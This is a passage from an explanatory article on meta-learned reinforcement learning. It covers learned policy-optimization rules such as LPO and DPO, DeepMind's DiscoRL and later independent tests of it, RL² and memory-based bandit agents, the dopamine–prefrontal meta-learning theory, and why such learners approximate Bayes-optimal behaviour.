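The second line covers actions that turned out worse than expected. For $A=-1$, the objective lowers the action's probability to about 56% of its old value and pushes it back up if it falls further. For $A=-2$ the balance point is about 70%, so an action that looks worse loses less probability. PPO stops pushing the probability down but doesn't push it back up. The learned rule therefore keeps the agent trying actions that currently look poor. For good actions, PPO's incentive to raise the probability disappears abruptly when the ratio of new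 to old probability reaches $1+\epsilon$, while DPO's fades gradually, and sooner when the advantage is very large. Lu and colleagues suggest that extreme advantages may come from errors in the value estimate. On Ant, policies trained with LPO and DPO stayed more random than PPO's throughout training, even without an exploration bonus.

LPO and DPO both beat PPO on most of the simulated robots tested, with ten runs per method, and DPO matched LPO. Both used the settings chosen for PPO without retuning, which if anything favored PPO. But the researchers caution that the learned rule may have adapted to details of the PPO code they built on. A version that did not start from PPO rediscovered clipping only for negative advantages, and it performed much worse despite two days of meta-training on 350 TPUs. Much of LPO's success therefore comes from the hand-designed rule it started from.

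### Networks, formulas or language models

Most learned rules are harder to interpret than LPO. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to obtain a rule. Black-box learning trains a network by evolution or outer gradients. Distillation then trains a second network, of the same size or smaller, to copy the first, while symbolic distillation fits a formula to the first network. Another method asks a language model, here OpenAI's o3-mini, to propose new algorithms as code, given a known algorithm to start from and the scores of its earlier proposals. The table gives the researchers' own ratings of these methods. Scalability there mainly means how well a method copes with many inputs and long runs.

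| Method | Environment samples | Meta-training time | Interpretability | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box learning | High | Slow | Bad | Best |
| Same-size distillation | No extra | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Smaller distillation | No extra | Medium | Bad | Good |
| Symbolic distillation | No extra | Medium to slow | Medium | Bad |
| Language-model proposal | Low | Fast | Good | Medium |

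The language model needs few samples because it tests only tens of candidates, whereas the evolutionary search that found Lion tested 30,000 in a single run. The language model's proposed replacements for LPO's drift function scored worst on the training environments and best on new ones, probably because they stayed close to PPO. It failed badly on OPEN, a learned optimizer for reinforcement learning that keeps PPO's loss and replaces Adam. OPEN has about 20 inputs, including measures of inactive neurons and training progress, and the language model could not combine them into a working rule. The method couldn't be applied to LPG because no known algorithm uses a prediction vector without a fixed meaning, as LPG does, so the search had no algorithm to start from.

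Distilling a network into another of the same size sometimes improved its results on new environments and required no extra samples. Formulas distilled from networks rarely outperformed them. Goldie and colleagues meta-trained each algorithm only once, and their language-model rules relied on settings tuned separately for each environment. Newer language models might handle OPEN's inputs better than o3-mini did. The study used outer gradients for LPG, as in the original, although *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) had found that evolution often produces better rules.

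### DiscoRL

LPG had mastered more Atari games as the number of training environments grew, and black-box learning was the method that scaled best. Google DeepMind took both the number of environments and black-box learning much further in DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature*. As in LPG, a network that starts with random weights, here called the meta-network, learns to set targets for a policy and for predictions that have no predefined meaning.

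*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper, lists five outputs for each agent. Besides the policy $\pi(s)$, there are two free prediction vectors, $y(s)$ for the state and $z(s,a)$ for each action. The remaining two have meanings that people chose, an action value $q(s,a)$ and an auxiliary prediction of the policy. DiscoRL therefore keeps the value function that LPG had dropped. The meta-network reads a short stretch of experience backwards and outputs the targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$, and the agent minimises

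$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[D(\hat\pi,\pi_\theta)+D(\hat y,y_\theta)+D(\hat z,z_\theta)+L_{\text{aux}}\big],$$

where $D$ is a divergence like the one in LPG and $L_{\text{aux}}$ trains the two conventional outputs. The meta-network also has a longer memory than LPG. In the released version, as Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, describes it, a second recurrent network carries its state from one update to the next throughout an agent's life.

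A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learns with the same meta-network. If $J$ is the reward the agents collect, the outer loop follows the meta-gradient

$$\nabla_\varphi J\approx\mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla_\varphi\theta)(\nabla_\theta J)\big].$$

The first factor measures how a change in the meta-network would have altered an agent's weights, and the second measures how the altered weights would change the agent's reward. The outer loop computes the first factor by backpropagating through a window of agent updates. Each agent runs for 20 to 200 million steps before a new one replaces it, so the meta-network continues to train on both inexperienced and experienced agents.

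The team discovered two rules this way. They discovered Disco57 using the 57 Atari games. For Disco103, they added ProcGen's games, which have randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30's three-dimensional tasks. The table combines DeepMind's account of the training environments with the results in those notes.

| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Meta-trained on it; score 13.86 | Meta-trained on it; similar score |
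| ProcGen | Unseen; beat the published methods compared | Meta-trained on it; better than Disco57 |
| DMLab-30 | Unseen | Meta-trained on it; better than Disco57 |
| Crafter (survival game) | Unseen; competitive | Unseen; human level |
| NetHack (dungeon game) | Unseen; third on a 2021 challenge leaderboard | Unseen; better than Disco57 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | Unseen | Unseen; close to MuZero, the best system |

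Disco57's Atari score of 13.86 is an interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. By convention, random play scores 0 on each game and a human reference player scores 1. Disco57 reportedly scored higher than any earlier published hand-designed rule, including strong actor-critic methods and methods that learn a model of the game. It also needed less computing time than MuZero, DeepMind's planning system.

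But Atari was Disco57's training set. Although the agents in the evaluation started from scratch, the rule could have adapted to features that Atari games share. The results on ProcGen and NetHack are therefore better evidence of meta-generalization. Disco103 also improved on unseen benchmarks: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Oh and colleagues attribute such gains to using more environments, with greater variety and complexity, and more experience. The effects of these factors are hard to separate because Disco103 also used nearly twice the compute.

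Discovering Disco57 took 64 hours on 1,024 TPU cores, and discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048. LPG had taken about a day on 16 cores of an older type, so Disco57 used roughly 170 times as many core-hours. The amount of experience grew much less, since Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in total, compared with about 10 billion for LPG. Much of the additional computation presumably came from training large image-based agents and differentiating through their updates.

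Analysis showed that Disco57's free predictions were more than value estimates under another name. They often spiked shortly before important events such as large rewards, and they contained information about how random the policy would soon become. They also depended on different parts of the screen than the policy and value did. Perturbing the predictions for later states considerably changed the targets for earlier ones, so the rule had learned a form of bootstrapping. No one has yet described precisely what each prediction means or produced a counterpart to DPO's two-line formula.

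### Independent tests in 2026

DeepMind released the code and Disco103's meta-parameters, so others can train agents with the rule without repeating its discovery. The independent studies from 2026 are preprints on small tasks, and none repeats the full-scale discovery or the published Atari evaluation.

Luo examined the memory that Disco103 carries between updates. In Catch, a simple game of catching a falling object, he multiplied all rewards by constants from 0.001 to 1,000, and agents learned well across the whole range. When he reset the memory to zero after every update, they learned well only with multipliers of 1 or more. The memory seems to help the rule adjust to small rewards, similar to how recurrent optimizers use their hidden state to adapt their step size.

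The evidence for Disco103's other apparent strengths was weaker. After Luo reversed the effect of the controls halfway through training, Disco103 recovered faster than DQN, a standard algorithm that learns action values from stored experience. When Luo cut DQN's store to the same size as Disco103's, DQN was slightly ahead, probably because it no longer learned from so much outdated experience. On an exploration test with rare rewards, Disco103 solved problems of the same depth as DQN and A2C. All 30 of Luo's runs on the full Atari version of Pong failed, but the first layer of the agent's network had become inactive in a check at one million steps, so his set-up may be at fault rather than the rule.

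In a second preprint, *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103 on tasks with two or more cooperating learners, which its discovery had not included. They compared it with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. In a kitchen game, MAPPO agents scored 18.5 with their training partners. With unfamiliar partners, they scored only 3.0, while Disco103 agents scored 10.0. In short runs of a navigation task, Disco103's team improved by 1.07 points. But when the researchers paired the trained agent with its partner's original, untrained policy, the agent did slightly worse than before training. The team's gain had come from the partner's learning and from the two adapting to each other.

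Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, reran the discovery procedure at a much smaller scale to test whether it needs games designed by people. He replaced them with 16 artificial games, in which random neural networks determine how the state changes and how much reward each move earns. Discovery took 225 million steps and about 616 GPU-hours. The resulting rule trained better agents than the untrained meta-network on all 26 games tested, including four held-out artificial games and six designed by people. However, it scored below DQN on all six human-designed games and below Disco103 on five of them.

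DQN also beat Disco103 on four of the six. Gaspard's agents were small networks that read the game's state directly and trained for only 4 million steps, so the result is weak evidence about the large image-based agents for which DeepMind developed the rule. It suggests that users training small agents for few steps shouldn't expect Disco103 to replace a standard algorithm. Gaspard made only one discovery run and cannot tell whether his own rule fell short because the random games were too alike or because meta-training ended too early.

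## Recurrent agents that learn with their weights frozen

Unlike DiscoRL's agents, a memory-based learner adapts to a new task without changing its weights. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) and Wang and colleagues at DeepMind developed reinforcement learning agents of this kind at about the same time, with nearly the same design. *RL²*, the paper by Duan's group, describes its method as fast reinforcement learning through slow reinforcement learning. Hoppmann and Scholz treat RL² as the first landmark in the line of memory-based meta-learning work that leads to DeepMind's much larger Adaptive Agent.

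### Reward as an input

An ordinary agent receives an observation and outputs an action. The reward goes to the training algorithm, which uses it to change the weights, so the agent doesn't need it as an input. But once the weights are frozen, such an agent may have no way of telling whether its last action paid off. Both groups therefore feed the previous action and reward back into a recurrent network, together with the current observation $o_t$:

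$$h_t=u(h_{t-1},\,o_t,\,a_{t-1},\,r_{t-1}),\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\,|\,h_t).$$

The network needs the action as well as the reward, because a payout of 1 is of little use without a record of which arm produced it. The 2001 network of Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell received the previous correct answer instead. Reinforcement learning provides no correct answers, so the agent learns only from the actions it tries.

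In RL², one task can consist of several episodes, such as repeated attempts at the same maze. An extra input marks the end of each episode, but the hidden state resets only when a new task begins, so during the second attempt the network can still use what it stored during the first. Duan and colleagues trained a gated recurrent network with 256 units using trust region policy optimization, a forerunner of PPO. Wang and colleagues trained an LSTM, with only 48 units in most experiments, using an actor-critic algorithm.

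As a control, Wang and colleagues removed only the reward input. Performance was at chance on every bandit, even the easiest. This is expected, because the better arm changes at random between tasks and a frozen network can't identify it without reward information.

### Why exploration pays

The outer loop adjusts the weights to maximise the reward collected over a whole task,

$$\mathbb{E}_{T\sim p(T)}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big].$$

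Duan and colleagues note that this is equivalent to minimising regret, the expected reward lost by not choosing the best action at every step. If arm $a$ of a bandit pays $\mu_a$ on average and the best arm pays $\mu^*$, the regret after $N$ pulls is $\sum_{t=1}^{N}(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t})$. Always pulling the best arm would earn $N\mu^*$ on average. This total doesn't depend on the agent's choices, so any increase in the agent's expected reward lowers its regret by the same amount.

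The objective has no explicit term for exploration, but an early action can add to the sum both through its own reward and through information that helps the network choose better later. Wang and colleagues designed an 11-armed bandit in which these two effects conflict. One of the first ten arms is the target and gives a reward of 5, while the other nine give 1. The eleventh arm gives a tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.2 means that arm 2 is the target. The target changes from task to task, and each task lasts five pulls.

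On the first pull, the eleventh arm pays 0.55 on average. Any of the other ten pays $0.1\times5+0.9\times1=1.4$. An agent trained to maximise its immediate reward would therefore never touch the eleventh arm. Over five pulls, however, buying the information first earns

$$0.55+4\times5=20.55$$

in expectation. The alternative is to try the ten arms one by one and stay with the target once it turns up. If it turns up on the first pull, the total is 25, and the totals for the second to fifth pulls are 21, 17, 13 and 9. Each of these cases has a probability of one in ten. In the remaining half of the tasks the target never turns up, and the total is 5. The average is

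$$\frac{25+21+17+13+9}{10}+\frac{5}{2}=11.$$

Using a pull to get information is worthwhile even in a two-pull task, where it yields a total of 5.55, compared with 3.2 for searching. The outer loop in this experiment discounted rewards by a factor of 0.8 per pull, which lowers the five-pull totals to about 12.4 and 6.8 but doesn't change their order.

The trained agent gave up immediate reward to get the information. It pulled the eleventh arm once, then pulled the target four times. Two standard bandit algorithms did not find this strategy. Thompson sampling draws one plausible set of payouts from its current beliefs and pulls the arm that is best in that draw. The eleventh arm is never the best in any plausible draw, so Thompson sampling searched among the other ten. The upper-confidence-bound method (UCB) adds an uncertainty bonus to each arm's average payout. It did even worse because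 it kept trying new arms after it had found the target.

The outer loop also has to explore. The eleventh arm is useless until the network learns to use its payout to choose the right next action, and the network can't learn this without sometimes pulling that arm. Wang and colleagues started meta-training with a bonus for random actions and gradually reduced it to zero. They also made the previous reward easier to use by giving the network a separate input for each possible value. With this training, the network learned to explore by pulling the eleventh arm just once.

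### RL² against hand-designed methods

Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandits without any such hidden structure. Each arm gave a reward of either 1 or 0, and its probability of giving 1 was fixed and drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The table gives the total reward, averaged over 1,000 bandits. The greedy player always pulls the arm with the best average reward so far. Optimistic Thompson sampling draws several sets of reward probabilities for the arms and uses the most favourable values.

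| Pulls | Arms | Random | Greedy | Thompson | Optimistic Thompson | UCB | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 49.9 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 81.4 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
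| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 67.7 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 406.7 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 10 | 249.0 | 395.0 | 429.5 | 438.9 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 437.6 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The strongest competing method overall is the Gittins index, which computes one number for each arm from that arm's results alone and pulls the arm with the highest number. In an endless game with discounted rewards, it is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no method has a better expected result given the prior and the evidence. In a game of fixed length it can fall slightly short of optimal, although Wang and colleagues describe it as optimal there too. Duan and colleagues also had to approximate the index and used whichever approximation scored best in each setting.

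The ten-pull results are weak evidence about exploration, because the greedy player does as well as Gittins. The 100-pull results are more informative because the greedy player falls behind by 3.5 to 7.2 points, while RL² stays within a point of Gittins in every row. After 500 pulls, RL² trails Gittins, most clearly with 50 arms, where it scores 438.9 against 463.7. Even there, its gain over random play is 88% of the Gittins player's. The comparison was fair to the hand-designed methods, since Gittins and Thompson sampling received the true distribution of arms, and the researchers tuned every adjustable method separately for each setting.

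To test whether a network with 256 units was too small to keep track of 50 arms, Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture by supervised learning to copy the Gittins player's choices. On new bandits, it earned as much as the Gittins player, so weights that solve the problem exist, and the outer loop's reinforcement learning failed to find them. Supervised learning is easier here because it provides a correct choice for every pull, whereas in the outer loop, which of the 500 choices helped must be inferred from noisy rewards.

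The discount may also have contributed. Duan and colleagues set it to 0.99 per pull, so a reward 100 pulls ahead counts for 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 400 pulls ahead counts for less than 2%. With 50 arms, much of the benefit of careful exploration arrives that late. An outer loop with this discount would give too little weight to exploration, much as a short unroll biases a learned optimizer towards quick gains.

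The tasks with changing states were randomly generated Markov decision processes with 10 states and 5 actions. Episodes lasted 10 steps and always started in the same state. The table compares RL² with the best of six hand-designed methods at each number of episodes.

| Episodes | Random | Best hand-designed method | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.1 | 150.2 (BEB) | 156.2 |
| 25 | 250.2 | 427.8 (BEB) | 445.7 |
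| 50 | 499.7 | 930.7 (OPSRL) | 936.1 |
| 75 | 749.9 | 1449.2 (OPSRL) | 1428.8 |
| 100 | 999.4 | 1973.9 (OPSRL) | 1913.7 |

BEB adds a bonus for states and actions that the agent has rarely visited. OPSRL is an optimistic form of posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to decision processes. It draws a plausible process at the start of each episode and follows the best policy for that process.

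RL² again leads on short tasks, by about 4%, and trails on the longest, by 3%. There are 50 combinations of state and action, and ten episodes provide only 100 steps, or two per combination, which is too few to learn the whole process. Many of the hand-designed methods aim for low regret in the long run, so they may keep exploring when there's no time left to benefit. RL² trains on tasks of the length it will face, and Duan and colleagues think it learns to stop exploring sooner. As tasks get longer, that advantage shrinks and the outer loop's learning problem gets harder.

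### The same maze twice

The largest RL² experiment used mazes that the agent saw only as small first-person images. The agent earned 1 point for reaching a target and lost 0.04 for every step. Each task was two episodes in the same maze, with the target in the same place. A good agent should search efficiently in the first episode, then go straight to the target in the second.

Meta-training used 1,000 small mazes, and the tests used 1,000 others. In the small test mazes, the average successful path fell from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second. In larger mazes, which meta-training had not included, it fell from 180.1 to 151.8. The agent therefore passes the frozen-weights test, since a fixed skill at navigating mazes would not make the second path shorter.

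The agent's memory was unreliable, though. The second path was no longer than the first in 92% of the small mazes but only 71% of the large ones, and sometimes the agent searched again as if it had never found the target. Meta-training had never gone beyond two episodes, and when the researchers let the agent continue for five, its paths in small mazes lengthened again to about 44 steps. These figures come from the best run, and results varied greatly with the network's random starting weights.

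Wang and colleagues cite a related navigation experiment in which an agent with recurrent memory took about 100 steps to find a goal hidden in one of four alcoves and about 30 steps on each return visit. A control network that received only the current image showed no such improvement.

### Learning what the tasks have in common

Duan and colleagues mostly used tasks with little shared structure, so a general-purpose algorithm was a natural comparison. Wang and colleagues were more interested in tasks with regularities that such an algorithm would miss.

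The researchers began with bandits that had two independent arms and lasted 100 pulls. After training on 20,000 of these, or two million pulls, the agent had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB but somewhat higher than Gittins. The plotted results average the best 5 of 100 hyperparameter settings, which they chose on separate test tasks.

The researchers then linked the arms so that their probabilities of a payout always added up to 1, which made a loss on one arm evidence for the other. The probabilities were 0.1 and 0.9 in the easy version, 0.25 and 0.75 in the medium version, and 0.4 and 0.6 in the hard version. In the uniform version, the first probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The researchers trained agents on each of these four versions and on independent arms, then tested every agent on all five.

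| Trained on | Tested on linked arms | Tested on independent arms |
|---|---|---|
| Independent arms | Worse than agents trained on linked arms | Close to Gittins |
| Easy or medium | Good, including on uniform and hard bandits | Poor |
| Uniform | Good | Poor |
| Hard | Relatively poor on the other linked versions | Poor |

Agents trained on easy or medium bandits did as well on hard ones as agents trained on hard bandits, or marginally better. Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence of some generalization beyond the training distribution, but it seems to have required little generalization, because the same strategy is optimal at every difficulty. Suppose arm A gives a reward with probability $\theta$ and arm B with probability $1-\theta$. A win on A then has probability $\theta$, and so does a loss on B. Pulling either arm gives equally good evidence about $\theta$, so there is no reason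 to explore. The optimal strategy is to add the wins on A to the losses on B, add the wins on B to the losses on A, and pull the arm with the higher total. This works for all four linked versions because each treats the two arms symmetrically, so an agent that learned the strategy on easy bandits can use it unchanged on hard ones.

The rule is difficult to learn from hard bandits, because choosing the wrong arm lowers the average reward by only 0.2 per pull, compared with 0.8 on easy bandits, and the payouts are noisier. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest that the difficulty of the original problem may explain why agents trained on it transferred badly.

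The same rule goes wrong on independent arms. If A pays 60% of the time and B pays 90%, a player who starts with A will usually see more wins than losses and stay with A, because B would be worse if the arms were linked. The outer loop built the link between the arms into the weights, so experience within a task can't remove it.

### Learning rates that depend on the task

A learned procedure can also adjust how quickly it learns. In another bandit problem, the two probabilities still added up to 1, but they changed during the task, rarely in some tasks and often in others. The agent received no signal indicating which kind of task it was in.

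The Rescorla–Wagner rule, a classic model of animal learning, shows why this matters. It keeps an estimate $V$ of each option's value and updates it after a reward $r$ by

$$V\leftarrow V+\alpha\,(r-V).$$

With a small $\alpha$, the estimate averages over many past rewards, which is best when the probabilities are stable. If the probabilities keep changing, a large $\alpha$ is better because old rewards soon lose their influence. The best single value for this mixture of tasks was 0.5.

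The trained agent had lower regret than this rule, UCB or Thompson sampling. To estimate the agent's learning rate, Wang and colleagues fitted the Rescorla–Wagner rule to its choices in blocks of ten tasks of the same kind. The fit was better when each block could have its own learning rate, and the rates were higher in the blocks with frequent changes. In the same analysis of the fixed rule's choices, separate rates did not improve the fit, so the method wasn't producing the differences by itself. The fit to the agent's choices also improved when the model allowed for occasional unexplained choices, which suggests that the agent does something similar to the Rescorla–Wagner rule without following it exactly.

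### Behaviour that looks like planning

Psychologists use a two-step task to distinguish model-free learning, which repeats actions that led to reward, from model-based learning, which plans ahead using knowledge of how actions lead to states. In Wang and colleagues' version, the first action leads to state X with probability 0.75 and to state Y with probability 0.25, and the second action has these probabilities reversed. One state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The better state changes between tasks, but the transition probabilities stay the same.

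Model-free and model-based learners respond differently when an unlikely transition leads to a reward. Suppose the agent takes the second action, which rarely leads to X, but reaches X anyway and gets a reward. A model-free learner will tend to repeat the second action, whereas a model-based learner will switch to the first because it leads to X more reliably. The trained agent switched, and its choices matched the model-based pattern throughout, even though the outer loop had used a purely model-free algorithm.

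Wang and colleagues don't take this pattern as proof of planning, because a model-free learner that represents the situation in the right way can also produce it. They suspect that their network works like this. It would only need to store which state currently gives reward. Since the transitions never change, the outer loop could have built the matching action for each case into the weights, so the agent wouldn't have to work it out when choosing.

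### One look is enough

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow offered monkeys a choice between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. After several trials, he replaced both objects with new ones and repeated the test. At first the monkeys needed many trials to settle on the right object. After long practice, they made one arbitrary choice with each new pair and were then right every time, whether or not the first choice had found the food.

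Wang and colleagues turned Harlow's experiment into a task on a simulated screen. The agent had to centre its view on a cross, then turn towards one of two photographs. Choosing the correct photograph earned 1 point and choosing the other lost 1. The pair stayed the same for up to ten trials, with left and right positions assigned at random, and the test photographs had never appeared in meta-training. The successful agents chose the correct photograph from the second trial on, as Harlow's monkeys did. The same kind of agent also solved a harder version, in which only one photograph recurred and its partner was new on every trial, so the agent had to remember whether to choose the familiar photograph or avoid it.

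Even with the best settings, only 43% of training runs with a two-layer LSTM reached the highest possible performance, as did 26% of those with a single layer. The outer loop can produce one-shot learning, but whether it does depends heavily on the random starting weights.

### Dopamine and the prefrontal cortex

Harlow's task and the two-step task come from research on animals and people, and the DeepMind group later proposed that brains contain the same two loops. According to the standard account in neuroscience, brief changes in dopamine release signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward that arrived and the one the brain expected. This error resembles the gap that trains an actor-critic agent, and it strengthens or weakens synapses so that rewarded actions become more likely. But the activity of neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also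 reflects recent actions, rewards and values. The brain seems to have two systems for reinforcement learning, one based on synapses and one on neural activity.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) suggested that dopamine-driven learning trains a second learning system in the prefrontal cortex. In their theory, the prefrontal cortex and the deeper structures connected to it form a recurrent network that receives information about recent actions and rewards. Dopamine slowly adjusts the network's synapses over many related tasks, like an outer loop. Within a task, the animal learns mainly through changes in the network's activity, and this fast learning can work differently from the dopamine-driven kind.

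The team supported the theory with six simulations, all using networks with frozen weights at test time. One simulated a finding that the standard account has trouble explaining. Monkeys looked at a target on the left or right, only one of which earned them juice, and the rewarded side switched from time to time. As soon as a monkey discovered that the outcome for one target had changed, its dopamine response to the other target changed too, although it had no new experience with that one. The simulated network reproduced this effect. Its reward expectation came from recurrent activity that reflected which side was currently rewarded, so a single unexpected outcome changed the expectation for both targets.

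Another simulation modelled experiments that manipulate dopamine directly. When researchers blocked the dopamine signal while animals received food from one lever, the animals came to prefer that lever less. The usual explanation is that dopamine changed their synapses. Wang and colleagues fed the prediction error into their network as an input and altered it artificially. The network's preference shifted in the same way even though its weights were frozen, so the animals' behaviour can be explained with or without changes to synapses.

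In the network that adapted its learning rate, the activity of about 37% of the units tracked how quickly the probabilities were changing. Suppressing the two units that tracked this most closely lowered the measured learning rate, which is stronger evidence that they help set the learning rate than a correlation alone. The network's learning rates were orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 that the outer loop used to train it.

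To test for planning, the team gave a network a map of 32 states. The connections between states stayed the same, but the rewards were arranged differently in each task. The network received the rewards and had five steps to process them before it could move. On arrangements absent from training, it did almost as well as possible and better than a player who always took the shortest path to the largest reward. Its predictions of future reward became more accurate during the five steps. The hidden state apparently carried out some calculation that resembles planning, so the result is relevant to the dispute over mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for options that score well on an internal objective.

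These simulations show that the proposed arrangement could produce a wide range of known findings, but they are weaker evidence that the brain uses it. The researchers aimed to reproduce qualitative patterns, treated the prefrontal cortex as one uniform network in most simulations, and often trained that network on the same kind of task as they tested. In the simulated Harlow task, only 14 of 50 networks reached the best performance, and the published learning curve averages those 14. NeuWrite West's *How the brain learns to learn*, a popular account of the work, objects that the team did not show that the prefrontal cortex necessarily works this way.

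The theory makes testable predictions. Disrupting brief dopamine signals while an animal first learns a family of tasks should prevent model-based behaviour from developing. Disabling the prefrontal cortex should stop dopamine signals from reflecting task structure. Short bursts of dopamine should not change prefrontal synapses within seconds, and in 2018 the researchers knew of no evidence that bursts shorter than a minute could do so.

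Some of the most direct later evidence comes from mice. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, studied the orbitofrontal cortex, a region in the lower part of the prefrontal cortex. According to the summary in *IP²-RSNN* (2025), the mice adapted faster to reversals of reward as they gained experience across contexts. This improvement disappeared when the researchers inhibited the region or blocked a form of synaptic change there that depends on the enzyme CaMKII. The theory requires slow synaptic learning in the prefrontal cortex, so the result supports it, although it doesn't identify dopamine as the training signal. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, also connect meta-learning with changes in prefrontal activity.

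Human choices provide indirect support. In *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Binz and Schulz (2022) trained RL² agents while limiting how much information their weights could hold. With a tight limit, the agents chose noisily according to average reward. With a looser limit, they behaved more like Thompson sampling, and those with the most capacity also slightly preferred uncertain arms. In data from 44 people who each played 20 two-armed bandits, the agents described 32 people's choices better than any of the standard models did.

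Binz and Schulz then simulated a gambling task in which two risky arms lose 25 points per pull on average and two safer arms gain 25. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex keep choosing the risky arms, and so did the agents with the tightest limits on the information in their weights. This is consistent with the prefrontal cortex having a role in fast learning. But limiting the information in a network's weights is only an analogy for brain damage, and the study tests how people choose, not how their brains acquired the ability.

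No experiment described here contradicts the theory outright, but learning to learn has other possible explanations. In *IP²-RSNN*, a recurrent network of simulated spiking neurons learns faster from task to task under standard training, without an objective that rewards fast learning. The paper attributes this to intrinsic plasticity, a change in how readily each neuron responds. Seeing an animal learn faster with experience is therefore not enough to show that dopamine has trained a second learning system. Disrupting dopamine during early training, as Wang and colleagues proposed, would test that part of the theory more directly.

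## What the trained agent computes: the Bayesian account

On bandits of 100 pulls, RL² scored within a point of the Gittins index without being given a formula for balancing exploration against reward. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that this is to be expected, because a memory-based learner that fully minimises its meta-loss is Bayes-optimal by construction, with the task distribution as its prior.

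### The argument, with a coin

Suppose each task is a coin with its own probability $\theta$ of heads, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network receives the flips one at a time and outputs a probability for each possible result of the next flip. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual result.

The argument begins with what the outer loop measures. It draws $N$ coins, generates a sequence of $T$ flips from each, and averages the losses:

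$$\mathcal{L}(\varphi)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log\pi_\varphi\big(x^{(n)}_t\,\big|\,x^{(n)}_{<t}\big).$$

For large $N$, this approaches the expected loss under the task distribution. The coin's $\theta$ appears nowhere in the formula, so the network has to do well without knowing which coin it has. Consider all the training sequences that begin with two heads and a tail. Some come from nearly fair coins and others from coins that strongly favour heads, in proportion to how likely each coin was to produce that beginning. Bayes' rule prescribes exactly these proportions, and Ortega and colleagues therefore call the data Bayes-filtered. After $h$ heads and $k$ tails, the next flip in such data is heads with frequency

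$$\frac{\int_0^1\theta^{h+1}(1-\theta)^k\,d\theta}{\int_0^1\theta^{h}(1-\theta)^k\,d\theta}=\frac{h+1}{h+k+2},$$

which is 3/5 after two heads and a tail.

The next step is to find the predictions that minimise this loss. If $P$ is the true distribution of the next flip given the flips so far, and $\pi$ is the network's prediction, the expected loss at that step is

$$H(P)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi).$$

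The entropy $H(P)$ measures how unpredictable the flip is, and the network can't change it. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if $\pi=P$. A network that predicts 3/5 therefore has a lower expected loss than one that predicts 2/3, the share of heads so far. The outer loop only has to sample tasks, without applying Bayes' rule or solving an integral. Sampling is often possible when the exact Bayesian calculation is not.

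A recurrent network's predictions depend on the past only through its hidden state, so if two histories lead to the same state, the network will respond identically to whatever follows. An optimal network must therefore have different states for any two histories that require different predictions, now or later. A summary that preserves all these differences is a sufficient statistic. For the coin, the numbers of heads and tails are sufficient, because the order of the flips doesn't matter. Twenty flips can produce over a million sequences, but only 21 pairs of counts.

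Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM with 20 cells on sequences of ten flips and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The states formed a lattice that closely resembled the grid of possible counts. But the argument doesn't require such a compact memory, because a network that stored every flip in order could predict equally well and reach the same loss.

### From predictions to actions

In a bandit task, the outer loop maximises expected reward over the task distribution, and the policy that achieves the maximum is Bayes-optimal by definition. If each arm gives a reward of either 1 or 0, the agent needs two counts per arm, because the average reward alone is not enough.

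Suppose one arm is known to pay with probability 0.55, the other's probability could be anything from 0 to 1, and two pulls remain. Pulling the known arm twice earns 1.10 on average. The unknown arm has only an even chance of paying on the first pull. If it does pay, its estimated probability rises to 2/3 and the player stays with it. Otherwise the player switches. The expected total is

$$0.5+0.5\times\tfrac23+0.5\times0.55\approx1.108,$$

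so trying the unknown arm is slightly better. Now suppose it has already paid ten times and failed ten times. Its estimated probability is still 0.5, but another success would raise it only to about 0.52. The known arm would remain the better choice whatever happened, so there is no longer any reason to explore.

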